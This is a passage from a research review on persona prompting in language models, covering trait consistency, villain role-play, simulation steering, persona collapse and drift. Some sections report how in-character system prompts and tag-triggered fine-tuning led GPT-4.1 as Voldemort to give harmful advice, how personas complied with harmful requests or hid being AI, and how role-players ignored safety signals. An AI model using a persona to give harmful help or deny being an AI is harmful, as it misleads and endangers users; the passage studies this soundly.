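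Some kinds of description had a more consistent effect than others. In the largest Llama model, entropy (lower means more consistent) was 0.07 for characters described by mood, 0.23 for occupation, 0.27 for personality and 0.40 for politics. Results were most consistent in surveys, stories and posts. In single questions and chats, traits that the prompt specified were not significantly more consistent than traits it left out.

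The questions explain much of the description's apparent failure, because they were about things like family, free time and taste in music. A conservative character has little reason to bring up taxes when asked about music. Reusens and colleagues counted a text with no sign of the trait as a random choice between the labels, so a character who said nothing about politics counted as inconsistent. The characters were slightly more consistent in chats with follow-up replies than in single answers, apparently because they had more room to show their traits. Each chat contained only two replies from the character, so the results don't cover long conversations.

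Unless the prompt said otherwise, characters tended to be happy, agreeable, conscientious and open. Other traits that the prompt left out followed stereotypes. In the Qwen model that Reusens and colleagues examined most closely, every occupation except economist produced extraverts, and sad characters were more introverted and less conscientious than happy ones. If a prompt describes a soldier but not his manners or politics, the model will probably give him the ones it associates with soldiers.

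### Taking the name and playing the part

A character can also say who it is without behaving accordingly. *Personascope* (Berczi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) scores identity and behaviour separately. The identity score, Persona-Adoption Depth, runs from 0 to 1. It is high if the model introduces itself as the character, does not admit to being an AI or playing a role, and stays in character when asked to step out.

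The other score, Value Drift, covers conduct. It measures how far a model's answers to morally loaded questions move towards harm, compared with its default behaviour. Despite the name, it doesn't measure change over successive turns, and a character can score high in its first reply. A high score can reflect an accurate portrayal, since Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, ought to give worse advice than an assistant does. Curie, a harmless character, scored close to zero even when the model adopted the identity deeply, so the score is little use for judging how well a model plays characters who aren't villains.

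Berczi and colleagues used several methods to make GPT-4.1 play Voldemort: system prompts, biographical examples in the context, and further training on the character. In one version of that training, the character appeared only if the input contained a special tag.

| How GPT-4.1 became Voldemort | Persona-Adoption Depth | Value Drift |
|---|---|---|
| 32 examples in the context | 0.48 | 0.09 |
| Further training, with a tag | 0.59 | 0.09 |
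| Further training, without a tag | 0.72 | 0.41 |
| System prompt with the name only | 0.85 | 0.18 |
| System prompt that also asks for his voice and answers in character | 0.99 | 0.64 |

The versions gave nearly the same answer when asked who they were, but their behaviour differed much more. Asked how a leader could silence critical journalists, the version made from examples apologised and refused like an ordinary assistant, while the one with the full system prompt advised turning the public against the journalists.

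The system prompt "You are Lord Voldemort" was enough to produce a convincing identity, but his values showed up in the answers mainly when the prompt also told the model to answer in character. Three other phrasings of that instruction gave Value Drift scores between 0.56 and 0.66, so the effect doesn't depend on one choice of words. However, the evidence comes from a single villain and a model that readily takes on such roles. Claude Haiku 4.5 adopted the same character far less deeply.

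No combination of model and character produced a large shift towards harm without a deep identity, but many produced a deep identity without a large shift towards harm. For instance, a persona called Spiral, which a short seed text brings out in GPT-4o, scored 0.81 for depth and refused all 40 harmful requests. Post-training pushes hardest against a persona on harmful requests, so a character that refuses them may still behave differently from the assistant when arguing or haggling.

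### Descriptions that decide the result in advance

An author who wants a gullible healer should describe the healer as gullible in the prompt. But if a researcher studying whether gullibility spreads through a simulated village prompts every villager to believe the neighbours, the researcher learns only that the models follow instructions.

*The PIMMUR Principles* (2025; September 2026 version) audited 576 simulations of social behaviour from 350 papers. Two of its six criteria concern control by the prompt: agents should not be able to recognise the purpose of the experiment, and instructions should not push them towards the expected result. An instruction breaks the second criterion if the simulation would still run without it but the reported effect would probably disappear. Personality descriptions are allowed when they are part of the research question. For example, a study can use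 selfish agents to examine how selfish people share a common fund, but not to examine how people in general share one.

For the first criterion, six recent models correctly named the aim from the simulations' instructions in 65.2% of cases, up from 50.8% in an earlier pilot with older models and 39 papers. *The PIMMUR Principles* attributes the rise to more capable models, though the two sets of papers also differ. A model that can name the aim when asked may not take it into account while playing a villager.

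The same six models classified 50.6% of the prompts as steering the agents too much. This figure is less certain because the models disagreed widely. GPT-5.6 flagged 72% of the prompts, and Gemini 3.7 flagged 27%. On a sample of 33 simulations, the models' agreement with human verdicts averaged a kappa of 0.49. They often misclassified ordinary personality descriptions as steering, which would make the figure too high. But many papers do not publish their full prompts, so the models may also have missed some steering.

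Reruns of five published experiments give more direct evidence. The clearest one changed a single instruction. In a simulation of how fake news spreads, the original prompt said that humans often show confirmation bias and told the agents to do the same. On average, 56% of the agents believed the false story with this instruction and 33% without it. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is 12 to 35 percentage points. Agents given the instruction repeated it in their reasoning before accepting the story, while those without it often asked for independent verification. For scientific falsehoods, such as a claim about hurricanes at the equator, nearly every run ended with no believers within five rounds.

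Another rerun tested the telephone game, in which 15 agents pass a message down a chain. The original prompt told them to be as accurate as possible. When the researchers removed that line, the meaning decayed faster. The decay was not significantly different from that among agents told to be as inaccurate as possible (p = 0.079), though there may still be a real difference.

Two reruns changed much more than a line. One tested balance theory, which predicts, for example, that two people with a common enemy will be friends. In the original, each agent saw a list of who liked whom, and the prompt asked whether its opinion of another agent would become positive or negative. Some agents cited the theory by name in their reasoning. In the rerun, the agents had to work out the relationships from conversation, and the share of balanced groups of three fell from 60.7% to 34.4%. An agent with two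 friends who were enemies usually stayed friends with both, contrary to the theory. Tested separately, the switch to conversation made almost no difference, while hiding the experiment's purpose lowered the share by 26 points and giving the agents varied profiles lowered it by 14.

The other was about conformity. The original prompt showed an agent how many others had chosen each answer. In the rerun, the agent instead heard their opinions in a round-table discussion. The odds that it would change its answer were about 1.5 times as high in the original. People might also react differently to a vote count and a discussion, so the lower rate in the rerun doesn't prove that the original result was an artefact.

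The fifth effect persisted. A few agents still collected a large share of the friendships when newcomers to a social network chose friends after talking to them instead of reading how many friends each one had. *The PIMMUR Principles* says the effects it retested often vanished or reversed, but in most of its own figures they became smaller.

Even a seemingly neutral choice of wording can determine how a group behaves. In a simulation described in *ODD+LLM* (2026), agents had to agree on a shared convention. Most groups took 15 to 20 rounds when the prompts were in the third person, but with first-person prompts they agreed by round 5, and on a different convention. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) adds that the same change can have a dramatic effect in one model and almost none in another. An author therefore can't reliably tell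 which sentences in a prompt matter by rereading it, and has to delete them one at a time and rerun the scene.

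## Which characters are hard to produce from a description?

A persona prompt has to change the model's behaviour least when the character resembles the helpful assistant that post-training produces. Authors often want quite different characters, such as a schemer, a pupil who can't add fractions, or an innkeeper who refuses to be charmed. An author who needs forty villagers also wants them to differ from one another as real people do, and they may not, even if the model plays each one correctly.

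### Villains and egoists

Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Good to be Bad*, took 800 characters from scenes in novels, with 200 at each of four moral levels: paragons such as Jean Valjean, good people with flaws, egoists who put their own interests first, and villains who set out to harm others. The prompt told the model that it was an expert actor, then gave it the character's profile and the scene. A judge model listed everything in the resulting dialogue that did not fit the character and rated each error from 1 (minor) to 5 (severe). The score was:

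S = 5 − 0.5 × D − 0.1 × D_max + 0.15 × T

D is the sum of the error ratings, D_max is the worst single rating, and T is the number of turns the character speaks, which is included because characters who speak more have more chances to make errors. A villain who speaks ten times and makes two errors, rated 4 and 3, scores 5 − 3.5 − 0.4 + 1.5 = 2.6.

Villains also averaged about that across the models tested, all from 2025 or earlier. Paragons averaged 3.21, flawed but good characters 3.14, egoists 2.71 and villains 2.62. Most of the decline comes between flawed but good characters and egoists, so the difficulty starts with selfishness, and malice adds little. The decline is consistent but modest. Each rating point of error takes off half a mark, so the gap between paragons and villains is little more than one extra point of error per character.

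Yi and colleagues found that models often wrote open aggression where the character called for scheming. In one scene, the fairy queen Maeve wants to enter the tower of a paranoid king. In the novel, she tries to seduce him by taking on the shapes of other women. Claude Opus 4.1 had the two of them trade insults and threats, and its scene received 16 points of error. GLM-4.6, the best model at playing villains, wrote a wary exchange of smiles and hints, which received 8 points. Letting the models reason before they replied did not help.

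They blame safety training, because deceit, hypocrisy and selfishness were among the traits with the largest deductions. Their trait data support this explanation less than they suggest. Loyal villains had larger average deductions (3.74) than deceitful (3.54) or cruel ones (3.33), and safety training hardly discourages loyalty. They also single out the Claude models as strongly aligned and therefore especially poor at playing villains. But with reasoning off, Claude Opus 4.1's score fell by 0.75 points from paragons to villains, about as much as Grok 4 Fast's (0.72) and Qwen3-Max's (0.71).

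Jun, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents*, tested five open models that the earlier test had not covered, and all five also did worse with immoral characters. They used 211 profiles of about 600 words each, roughly half for characters from films and series and half for invented ones. In interviews, where most scores were near 4.5, immoral characters scored 0.20 to 0.35 points lower. In 18-turn scenes with three characters, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 44.8 when at most one character was immoral and 35.6 when two or three were. Scores differed little between famous and invented characters, or between profiles written as a list of fields and those written as continuous prose.

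The models had the most trouble with motives. Scores stayed fairly steady as more of the characters had immoral personality traits, but fell steeply as more of them had immoral goals and values. Reversing only the motives in a profile had about half the effect of reversing everything. Fully rewriting good characters as bad lowered scores in the scenes by about 20 points, while rewriting bad characters as good raised them by only 2 to 3, so rewriting a profile probably lowers scores somewhat in itself.

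Getting a villain to state bad values is much easier. GPT-4.1 gave ruthless advice as Voldemort once its prompt told it to answer in character. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026), three models filled in a moral questionnaire as eight toxic characters, including a gossip columnist who enjoys humiliating people, and consistently reported little concern for care or fairness. Maeve has to hide her aims from another character for a whole scene, which no questionnaire tests.

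### Characters who know less than the model

Trainee teachers could practise on simulated pupils if the pupils had the right gaps in their knowledge. Apartsin, Sason and Aperstein (2026), in *Toward a Benchmark for Controllable Simulation of Imperfect Students*, wrote persona prompts that listed the areas of school mathematics a pupil had mastered and those the pupil had forgotten. The four areas in fourth grade give 2⁴ = 16 possible pupils, and the three in fifth grade give 2³ = 8. Claude, DeepSeek and GPT-4o each played every pupil, answering 100 multiple-choice questions for that pupil's grade.

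Let k be 1 for a mastered area and 0 for a forgotten one, a the share of correct answers in that area, and K the number of areas. The distance between the pupil in the prompt and the pupil in the answers is:

error = √( (1/K) × Σ (k_i − a_i)² )

If the prompt describes a pupil who has mastered measurement and algebra but forgotten whole numbers and fractions, a model that ignores it and answers everything correctly has an error of √(2/4) = 0.71. A model that answers half the questions in each area correctly has an error of 0.5, whichever areas the pupil has mastered.

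Instructions alone or examples alone gave errors between 0.46 and 0.59, not much better than a pupil who gets half of everything right. With both, the error fell to 0.08 in fourth grade and 0.12 in fifth. These figures probably don't hold for all three models, because GPT-4o still answered 38% of the fourth-grade fraction questions correctly when it was supposed to have forgotten fractions.

Claude suppressed its knowledge most thoroughly, getting every fourth-grade fraction question wrong when prompted to. But each question had four options, so a pupil who has forgotten fractions and guesses will be right about a quarter of the time. To get every question wrong, a model more or less has to know the correct answers and avoid them. The prompts specified consistent mistakes and the error formula rewards them, so Claude followed the prompts well, but the pupil it simulated was rather unrealistic.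 Real pupils' mistakes often come from faulty reasoning. They might, for example, add the tops and bottoms of 3/4 and 1/8 to get 4/12. A teacher needs to see that reasoning, but Apartsin and colleagues scored only the chosen option.

### Characters who refuse

The innkeeper is supposed to be unhelpful, at least to strangers. *RoleFUZZER* (Ghate, Saxon and colleagues, 2026) tested a more extreme character, an undead king in a game who must stay menacing, reject any alliance and never step outside the story. He has to relent only if the player gives a real safety signal, such as the agreed word "lantern" or a statement that they are under 18. Simulated players held 240 eight-turn conversations with each of three models.

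Claude Haiku 4.5 broke character in 73% of its conversations, especially when players tried to pause the scene or talk about the game itself. Qwen3-32B and Gemma 4 31B had the opposite problem, ignoring the player's safety signals in 58% and 62% of conversations. Ordinary players would see fewer of these failures, because the test software looked for players who would cause them and reused the ones who did. But the same difficulty appeared in kinder roles that require a model to withhold something. Qwen3-32B, playing a tutor who must not give complete solutions, gave them in 84% of conversations.

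Therapists in training need clients who resist, but according to *PatientAct* (2026), clients simulated from a profile in the system prompt are too cooperative. They confide readily, accept the therapist's view of their problem and resolve it within one session. Adding the word "resistant" makes them resist whether the therapist is kind or dismissive. A real client may talk freely about poor sleep but avoid talking about childhood, and open up as trust grows. *Beyond Compliance* (2026) describes a model trained to play resistant clients. An author who relies on a prompt can at least state what the character resists and what would change their mind. The innkeeper's prompt, for example, specifies that winning her over takes several weeks.

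In *Breaking the Assistant Mold*, Qraitem, Saenko and Plummer (2026) used two existing methods to generate 1,000 characters each for ten settings, from a Texas football town to a magical kingdom. Nearly all the characters agreed with moral statements and answered questions directly, much like the overly polite villagers of Generative Agents. They then made characters whose descriptions included a moral outlook or a way of reacting to questions, such as refusing, deflecting or mocking them. These characters disagreed and refused far more often.

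The test shows that models can follow an instruction to refuse, at least for a single reply. It is less clear that the original characters were at fault. The moral statements included "You should not steal things from other people", and the questions included one about the character's favourite animal. Most real people would agree with the statement and answer the question.

### When a whole cast is too alike

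In *The Chameleon's Limit*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied what they call persona collapse, in which a model given many different descriptions produces a group of characters far less varied than a group of people. Checking the characters one at a time can miss this, because each may fit its own description. They measured coverage, uniformity and complexity, which are easiest to picture with two traits.

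Suppose 25 real villagers rate their own suspicion and talkativeness from 1 to 5, and each combination of ratings occurs once, so the villagers form a 5-by-5 grid on a chart. Each villager is the centre of a circle that just reaches the nearest neighbours. Coverage is the share of these circles that contain at least one simulated villager. If every simulated villager is either trusting and silent, near (1, 1), or suspicious and talkative, near (5, 5), only 6 of the 25 circles contain one, so coverage is 0.24.

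Uniformity shows whether the characters form clumps. Let u be the average distance from a random point on the chart to the nearest simulated villager, and w the average distance from a simulated villager to the nearest other one. The measure is:

H = u / (u + w)

For villagers scattered at random, the two distances are about equal and H is about 0.5. In the two clumps, u might be 2 and w 0.1, so H = 2/2.1 ≈ 0.95. Evenly spaced villagers would score below 0.5.

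If the simulated villagers are spread along the diagonal, the more suspicious ones are always more talkative. They reach 13 of the 25 circles (0.52), but anyone who knows how suspicious a villager is can work out how talkative they are. Complexity reflects this dependence because it estimates how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance. Doubling the distance doubles the number of neighbours along a line, which gives a complexity of 1, and quadruples it on a filled chart, which gives a complexity of 2.

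In the real test, the chart had 44 dimensions, one for each statement in a Big Five questionnaire. Eight models answered as 1,144 characters with 26 attributes each, including nationality, politics and hobbies. The human answers came from 2,058 people in the United States. These are the results for seven of the models:

| Who answered | Coverage | Uniformity | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.00 | 0.57 | 14.4 |
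| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.47 | 0.69 | 5.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, further trained on literary characters | 0.16 | 0.91 | 4.6 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.64 | 0.70 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3 32B, further trained on characters | 0.56 | 0.72 | 4.6 |
| HER-32B (Qwen3 32B, trained on characters, then by reinforcement) | 0.38 | 0.65 | 6.8 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.80 | 0.71 | 7.3 |
| MiniMax-M2-Her | 0.06 | 0.50 | 22.3 |

Nearly all the simulated groups were more tightly clustered than the people and varied in fewer ways. Increasing the number of characters from 50 to 1,100 barely narrowed the gap. Further training on characters made the results worse for both Llama and Qwen. The retrained Llama gave the middle answer, 3, to 84% of the statements. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good replies, then raised Qwen's complexity but moved the group further from the human answers. This last comparison is approximate because Xiao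 and colleagues trained the version before reinforcement learning themselves, as a stand-in for an unavailable stage of HER-32B.

Characters played by MiniMax-M2-Her, a model made for role-play, give answers that lie almost entirely outside the human range and only loosely follow the descriptions. When one of these characters introduced itself three times, the three texts differed almost as much as texts by different characters. The model would still look best if it were judged on uniformity and complexity alone.

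The persona prompts may account for some of the clumping. They set each Big Five trait to low, neutral or high, which allows only 3⁵ = 243 combinations, whereas people's traits vary continuously. Most of the complexity scores are also fairly close to 5, roughly as expected if a character's answers depended on its five trait levels and little else.

The models that followed the assigned levels most closely also exaggerated them. Whenever the rank correlation between assigned level and score was above 0.9, the "high" and "low" characters were more than 6 within-group standard deviations apart. In Qwen3 32B the gap was 13.7. The top and bottom thirds of a bell curve are about 4 apart by the same measure, so Qwen's characters are exaggerated even by that standard. Xiao and colleagues instead compare the gaps with typical differences of 0.1 to 0.5 between groups of people, which is less fair because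 those groups were not selected for the trait.

A cast of characters can respond alike in one task and differently in another. The retrained Llama gave the narrowest range of answers about personality but the widest range on 131 moral scenarios. In self-introductions, characters mentioned their gender 89% of the time and their country 86%, but their age only 30% and their social class 23%. An author who wants class to matter in the village will probably have to describe how it affects what people do.

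### Telling five characters apart

One way to test a small cast is to remove the names and try to match each line to its speaker. Amin, Salminen and Jansen (2026) ran this test with software in *How to Model AI Agents as Personas?*. They collected 41,300 posts from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, sorted them by meaning into five groups, and had GPT-4o turn each group into a character. The five characters then exchanged 44 messages about whether AI agents should act without permission.

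The software compared the embedding of each message with those of the five character profiles. It matched 33 messages (75%) to the right character, compared with 20% expected by chance. It also converted the similarities into probabilities, and gave the right character an average probability of 0.536, compared with 0.2 by chance.

The count of 33 is the more useful figure, because the probabilities depend on a setting the researchers chose. With s for similarity:

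probability of character i = exp(s_i / 0.1) / Σ exp(s_j / 0.1)

A message that is 0.1 more similar to its own character than to each of the other four scores 0.40 at a softmax temperature of 0.1 and 0.65 at a temperature of 0.05.

| Character | Messages matched correctly | Average probability for the right character |
|---|---|---|
| Self-Modder, an engineer who optimises systems | 8 of 8 | 0.724 |
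| Degen Trader, a crypto speculator | 8 of 9 | not given here |
| Chaos Agent, who tests rules by breaking them | 7 of 9 | 0.513 |
| Loyal Companion, who keeps the group together | 7 of 9 | 0.464 |
| Existentialist, who looks for meaning | 3 of 9 | 0.288 |

The software misidentified the speaker in more than half of the Existentialist's messages, usually as the Chaos Agent or the Loyal Companion. The Self-Modder was easy to identify by its technical vocabulary, but the Existentialist discussed autonomy in philosophical words that would suit anyone in the debate. Amin and colleagues did not ask human readers to match the messages to the characters, and readers might have recognised the Existentialist by her reasoning.

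Characters with distinct vocabularies can still make the same decisions. Near the end, a moderator asked the characters to choose between an agent that always waits for permission and one that acts freely but sometimes causes disruption. The Chaos Agent chose the one that acts freely, and the Self-Modder did not reply. The other three chose the one that waits, even the speculator, who makes a living from quick, risky trades. Characters can grow more alike as they talk, so an author should compare their first answers as well as their last.

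### Training, stereotypes or vague descriptions?

The best evidence that post-training weakens villains comes from Jun and colleagues, who tested OLMo 3.1 32B before and after preference training, which teaches a model to favour the kind of reply that raters prefer. The gap in scores between moral and immoral scenes grew from 4.5 to 7.6 points. On the part of the score that measures fidelity to the character, moral scenes rose slightly, from 15.9 to 16.7, while immoral ones fell from 13.4 to 7.0. Preference training therefore made the portrayal of villains worse, but it doesn't explain the gap that existed before it. The earlier version had already been through some post-training, which could have caused that gap, or scenes full of conflict and manipulation could be harder to write.

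Xiao and colleagues call alignment training a plausible but unproven cause of persona collapse. All eight models they tested had already gone through post-training. Comparing them with models that hadn't would be hard to interpret, because those models can't reliably follow a persona prompt. The study also included no general-purpose models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so it is unknown whether those collapse in the same way.

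Stereotypes in the training text help explain what a model adds when a description leaves out details, such as the extraverted manner it gives to most occupations. They don't explain the answers to the moral scenarios well. If the models had relied on political stereotypes, a character's politics would have predicted its judgements, but politics explained at most 0.5% of the variation in any model.

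Vague descriptions best explain the missing refusals, since characters refused once instructed to in the prompt. But longer descriptions alone are not enough. Models played villains badly even with 600-word profiles, and the simulated populations were too uniform even with 26 attributes per character. The simulated pupils came close to their profiles only when the prompt combined rules for what to get right and wrong with examples of both.

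## When does drift begin, how fast is it, and does it stop?

Most of the results so far concern a character's first reply or a short scene. Even a character that starts close to its description may change over a longer conversation. An early study, *Measuring and Controlling Persona Drift in Language Model Dialogs*, had chatbots talk to each other and found that Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 drifted significantly within eight rounds, where a round is one utterance by each speaker.

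*Examining Identity Drift in Conversations of LLM Agents* (Choi, Hong and colleagues, 2024) compared nine models. Two copies of a model discussed 36 personal themes, such as friendship, regret and death, and the researchers used psychological questionnaires to look for changes in how the model presented itself. Larger models changed more. A persona prompt did not clearly reduce drift in GPT-4o or the largest Llama 3.1, which the researchers chose because they drifted strongly.

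In the main comparison, though, the models had no persona prompt, so there was no description to drift from. The smaller models often talked about being an AI, while the largest ones talked about embarrassing memories and their mothers. A model that makes up a life as it goes along may have more that can change. In later work, larger models drifted less than smaller ones when they were assigned characters.

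### Interviews and errands

Luz de Araujo and colleagues used a fixed list of 102 user messages, one per round, instead of a second chatbot, so that a partner's behaviour could not influence the character's. Seven models played the characters: a small and a larger version each of Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and Llama-Nemotron, plus Gemini 2.5 Flash. The eight characters included HAL 9000, the murderous computer from *2001*, and Michael Scott, the clueless manager from *The Office*. Every persona prompt included an instruction not to reveal that the model was an AI, even if asked.

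The user either interviewed the character or made everyday requests that real people had sent to chatbots, such as one for a shortbread recipe. The judge model's ratings for background, style and staying in the role declined in both kinds of conversation. With everyday requests, they were significantly below their starting level by round 7 and never recovered, while in interviews they were significantly lower only in the final rounds.

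Gaston has little occasion to boast in a recipe, which may lower the ratings in task conversations even without drift. But this does not explain why the ratings kept falling within each kind of conversation, since the order of the messages varied.

Direct questions about the character revealed a decline much earlier in the interviews. By the second of the ten test points, at about round 11, the answers were significantly worse than at the start in both interviews and task conversations. A character may therefore keep up its manner through most of a long interview while its answers about its own past and expertise get worse. These rounds mark only when a decline became large enough to detect across all the models and characters together, so it may have begun earlier.

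The characters drifted even though the persona prompt was still in the context. The longest conversation ran to between 60,000 and 110,000 tokens, depending on the model, and the smallest context window (the most text a model can take in at once) was 131,000 tokens. The task conversations contained more text, but they still did worse when Luz de Araujo and colleagues compared conversations at the same number of tokens. Larger models lost less fidelity than smaller ones, but the loss was still significant in the largest.

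### What the characters turned into

As the conversations went on, the characters' Big Five profiles moved away from their reference profiles and towards that of the default model, which had no persona prompt. The wording of their replies changed in the same direction. The researchers used software to find combinations of words that distinguished a character's first answers from the default model's. For Gaston, one such combination was his name with "fights", while the default model's answers more often contained phrases like "as an AI". In the characters' later answers, their own typical combinations became rarer and the default model's became more common. By the last round, the software found 41% fewer combinations that separated the two (95% confidence interval 37% to 46%).

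A character that drifts back towards the assistant can get better at general tasks, such as converting a decimal number to binary. At first, the characters did worse on these tasks than the default model. During the interviews, their answers improved to the default model's level. In the task conversations, their answers improved for a while and then got worse. The default model's answers also got worse, so the later decline is probably an effect of long conversations in general.

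The judge model's verdicts on these general tasks agreed poorly with a human's. A second test avoids this problem by using a program to check whether a reply obeys an exact rule, such as using at least four different coordinating conjunctions. The characters again scored lower than the default model in most rounds, but all the averages were between roughly 23% and 27%. Playing a character seems to make a model worse at following instructions, though only slightly on this test.

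The effect on refusals was larger. At the start, the characters complied with harmful requests more often than the default model, and refused harmless ones more often too. Over the conversation, they refused harmful requests increasingly often, until they were about as strict as the default model. In one example, Gemma 3 27B played the vampire Lestat and was asked how to kill someone as painfully as possible. It offered advice when there was no earlier conversation, but flatly refused after 102 rounds of interview.

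That is an improvement in safety, but the same process can spoil a harmless scene. Mary Sibley, a scheming witch played by the same model, first gave advice on staging a massacre for a television show and later refused to. Refusals of harmless requests became more common over the interviews and less common over the task conversations. Some of these refusals were in character rather than signs of drift. Juno, a sarcastic teenager, declined to give Minnie Mouse's home address, saying she was not some Disney character's personal assistant.

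Other characters have changed in the same direction. In *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026), three models played sarcastic and cold characters for 100 turns. The sarcastic ones became less hostile, especially when a DeepSeek or GPT model played them, and the cold ones became warmer in all three models.

### Eighteen turns with a neutral listener

Those experiments compared a character with its description or with the default model. The second experiment by Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues also compared what a character said about itself with how observers rated it. The seven models from their first experiment again played people with strong, moderate or weak signs of ADHD, in 1,370 conversations of 18 turns. Each character described its working day to a second model, which asked simple questions and offered no opinions. After turns 6, 12 and 18, the character filled in the 36-point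 questionnaire and three judge models rated the conversation so far.

| Persona | Self-report, turn 6 | Self-report, turn 18 | Observers, turn 6 | Observers, turn 12 | Observers, turn 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong signs | 28.2 | 28.4 | 17.5 | 15.3 | 14.0 |
| Moderate signs | 16.8 | 16.8 | 13.2 | 11.7 | 10.8 |
| Weak signs | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| No persona prompt | 14.9 | 15.3 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.8 |

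The self-reports hardly changed, while the observer ratings fell by 3.5 points for characters with strong signs and 2.4 for those with moderate signs. Scores for characters with weak signs stayed steady, but they could not have fallen any further, so we can't infer much from them about whether those characters drifted.

The decline may have started before turn 6. Observers rated the single accounts in the first experiment more than two points higher than the conversations at turn 6, for both strong and moderate cases. Early drift could explain part of that gap, but one long account also has more room for symptoms than a few short replies.

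The averages combine models that behaved quite differently. These are the observer ratings for characters with strong signs, with the change for moderate ones in the last column:

| Model | Turn 6 | Turn 12 | Turn 18 | Change, strong | Change, moderate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 19.7 | 19.4 | 18.4 | −1.3 | +0.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20.3 | 19.9 | 18.7 | −1.6 | −0.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 15.0 | 13.9 | 11.9 | −3.1 | −2.3 |
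| Grok 4.1 | 15.9 | 12.9 | 12.4 | −3.5 | −2.9 |
| GPT OSS 120B | 17.1 | 13.7 | 12.7 | −4.4 | −3.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 16.6 | 14.3 | 11.8 | −4.8 | −3.6 |
| GPT 5.1 | 17.5 | 13.5 | 12.0 | −5.5 | −4.7 |

Scores fell faster at first on average, but not for every model. For GPT 5.1, GPT OSS and Grok, most of the decline came between turns 6 and 12, while Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek declined more after turn 12. Gemini, Claude and GPT 5.1 also served as the judges. They include both the steadiest models and the least steady one, so favouritism towards their own characters is unlikely to explain the ranking.

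The wording of the description also mattered a little. Scores for strong cases fell by 4.0 points when the description used adverbs and by 2.7 when it used numbers. Scores for moderate cases fell by 2.7 and 1.3 points respectively, but the moderate characters described in numbers had started almost six points lower and so had less room to fall.

Models begin to drift at different times even when they haven't been assigned a character. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested how well models maintain their default assistant persona in very long programming sessions. Some models drifted almost immediately, others drifted after tens of steps, and one hardly drifted at all.

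### How a cumulative rating hides drift

At turn 18, the judges in the ADHD experiment rated everything since turn 1. Their last score thus still included the first six turns, when the symptoms were most visible. Suppose that a judge simply averages over the text. Let s₁, s₂ and s₃ be the scores that the three blocks of six turns would get on their own, and C₁, C₂ and C₃ the cumulative ratings:

- C₁ = s₁
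- C₂ = (s₁ + s₂) / 2
- C₃ = (s₁ + s₂ + s₃) / 3

The published averages for strong cases are 17.5, 15.3 and 14.0, which makes it possible to work backwards:

- Turns 1 to 6: s₁ = 17.5
- Turns 7 to 12: s₂ = 2 × 15.3 − 17.5 = 13.1
- Turns 13 to 18: s₃ = 3 × 14.0 − 2 × 15.3 = 11.4

On this assumption, the characters' behaviour changed by 6.1 points, not 3.5. For moderate cases, the three blocks would score 13.2, 10.2 and 9.0, a fall of 4.2 points instead of 2.4. Real judges may not average evenly. A judge who gives full marks for any symptom that has appeared once would report no change, even if the character had stopped showing symptoms after turn 6.

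In *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026), a later experiment by the same group, judges rated only the latest four turns, on a 54-point scale. The scores of characters without any reminders fell from 27.5 to 7.6 points by turn 28. This drop can't be compared directly with the earlier one because the scales and conversation lengths differed. As a share of the scale, the score fell from 51% to 14% over 24 turns, or about 1.5 percentage points per turn. In the earlier experiment, the scores for the reconstructed blocks, averaged over strong and moderate cases, fell from 43% to 28% over 12 turns, or about 1.2 percentage points per turn. If both experiments counted turns in the same way, the characters drifted at fairly similar speeds.

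The comparison is rough because the later experiment used newer models, a different set of symptoms and a chat between two students about their school day. Each rating also covers only four turns, and the character's two replies in that span can't show many of the 18 symptoms on the scale. The first replies, in which the student sums up the day, may touch on more symptoms than later replies about a single piece of homework. This could explain some of the steep fall before turn 8, but not all of the decline, because reminding the model of its persona slowed it.

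### Does drift level off?

After turn 8, the characters without reminders kept losing about 2.4 points every four turns, and the decline had not stopped by turn 28. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, argue that drift does not grow without limit but settles at a stable level. They measured how far a smaller model departs from GPT-4.1, which served as the reference. At each turn, both models receive the same conversation and the same original goal. With q(y) for the probability that the tested model gives to y as the next token, and p(y) for GPT-4.1's, the measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

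D = Σ q(y) ln( q(y) / p(y) )

D is 0 if the two models assign the same probabilities, and it grows as the tested model gives more probability to tokens that are unlikely under GPT-4.1. Suppose the innkeeper can only pour the drink or ask for coins. The tested model gives these options probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and GPT-4.1 gives each 0.5. Then D = 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.53 − 0.16 = 0.37.

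Dongre and colleagues propose that a large divergence tends to shrink again, because the model goes back to the important parts of its context. Random variation pushes D up or down at every turn, and a reminder pushes it down. To test this, they fitted a straight line to the change from one turn to the next:

D(t+1) − D(t) = a + b × D(t) + noise

If b is negative, the divergence should settle around D* = −a/b, where the expected change is zero. For Llama 3.1 8B, a was 29.2 and b was −1.43, so D* is 20.4. The equation predicts that D will fall by about 7 from 25 and rise by about 8 from 15.

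These figures come from an eight-turn task in which the model had to keep rewriting a passage as exactly three bullet points in an academic tone, while the user asked for a more conversational style or a personal anecdote. In a second task, closer to playing a character, models acted as customers of a shop or an airline. Each customer had a goal, such as exchanging a keyboard, and a profile that might make them vague or keen on details. In both tasks, the divergence fluctuated without growing steadily.

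The flat curves are better evidence of a stable level than the fitted line is. If D varies randomly around a fixed average, independently at each turn, an unusually high value will usually be followed by a lower one, and b will be near −1 even though nothing is pulling the model back. The fitted values were −0.96 for GPT-4.1 and −1.05 for Llama 70B. Even a divergence that rose steadily would give a negative b if it also fluctuated at random. With only eight turns, a slow rise would be hard to spot.

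One of the fits contradicts the theory. In the equation, each turn multiplies the distance from D* by 1 + b. For Llama 8B with reminders, b was −2.44, so the multiplier is −1.44. The divergence would swing from one side of D* to the other, further each turn, and never settle.

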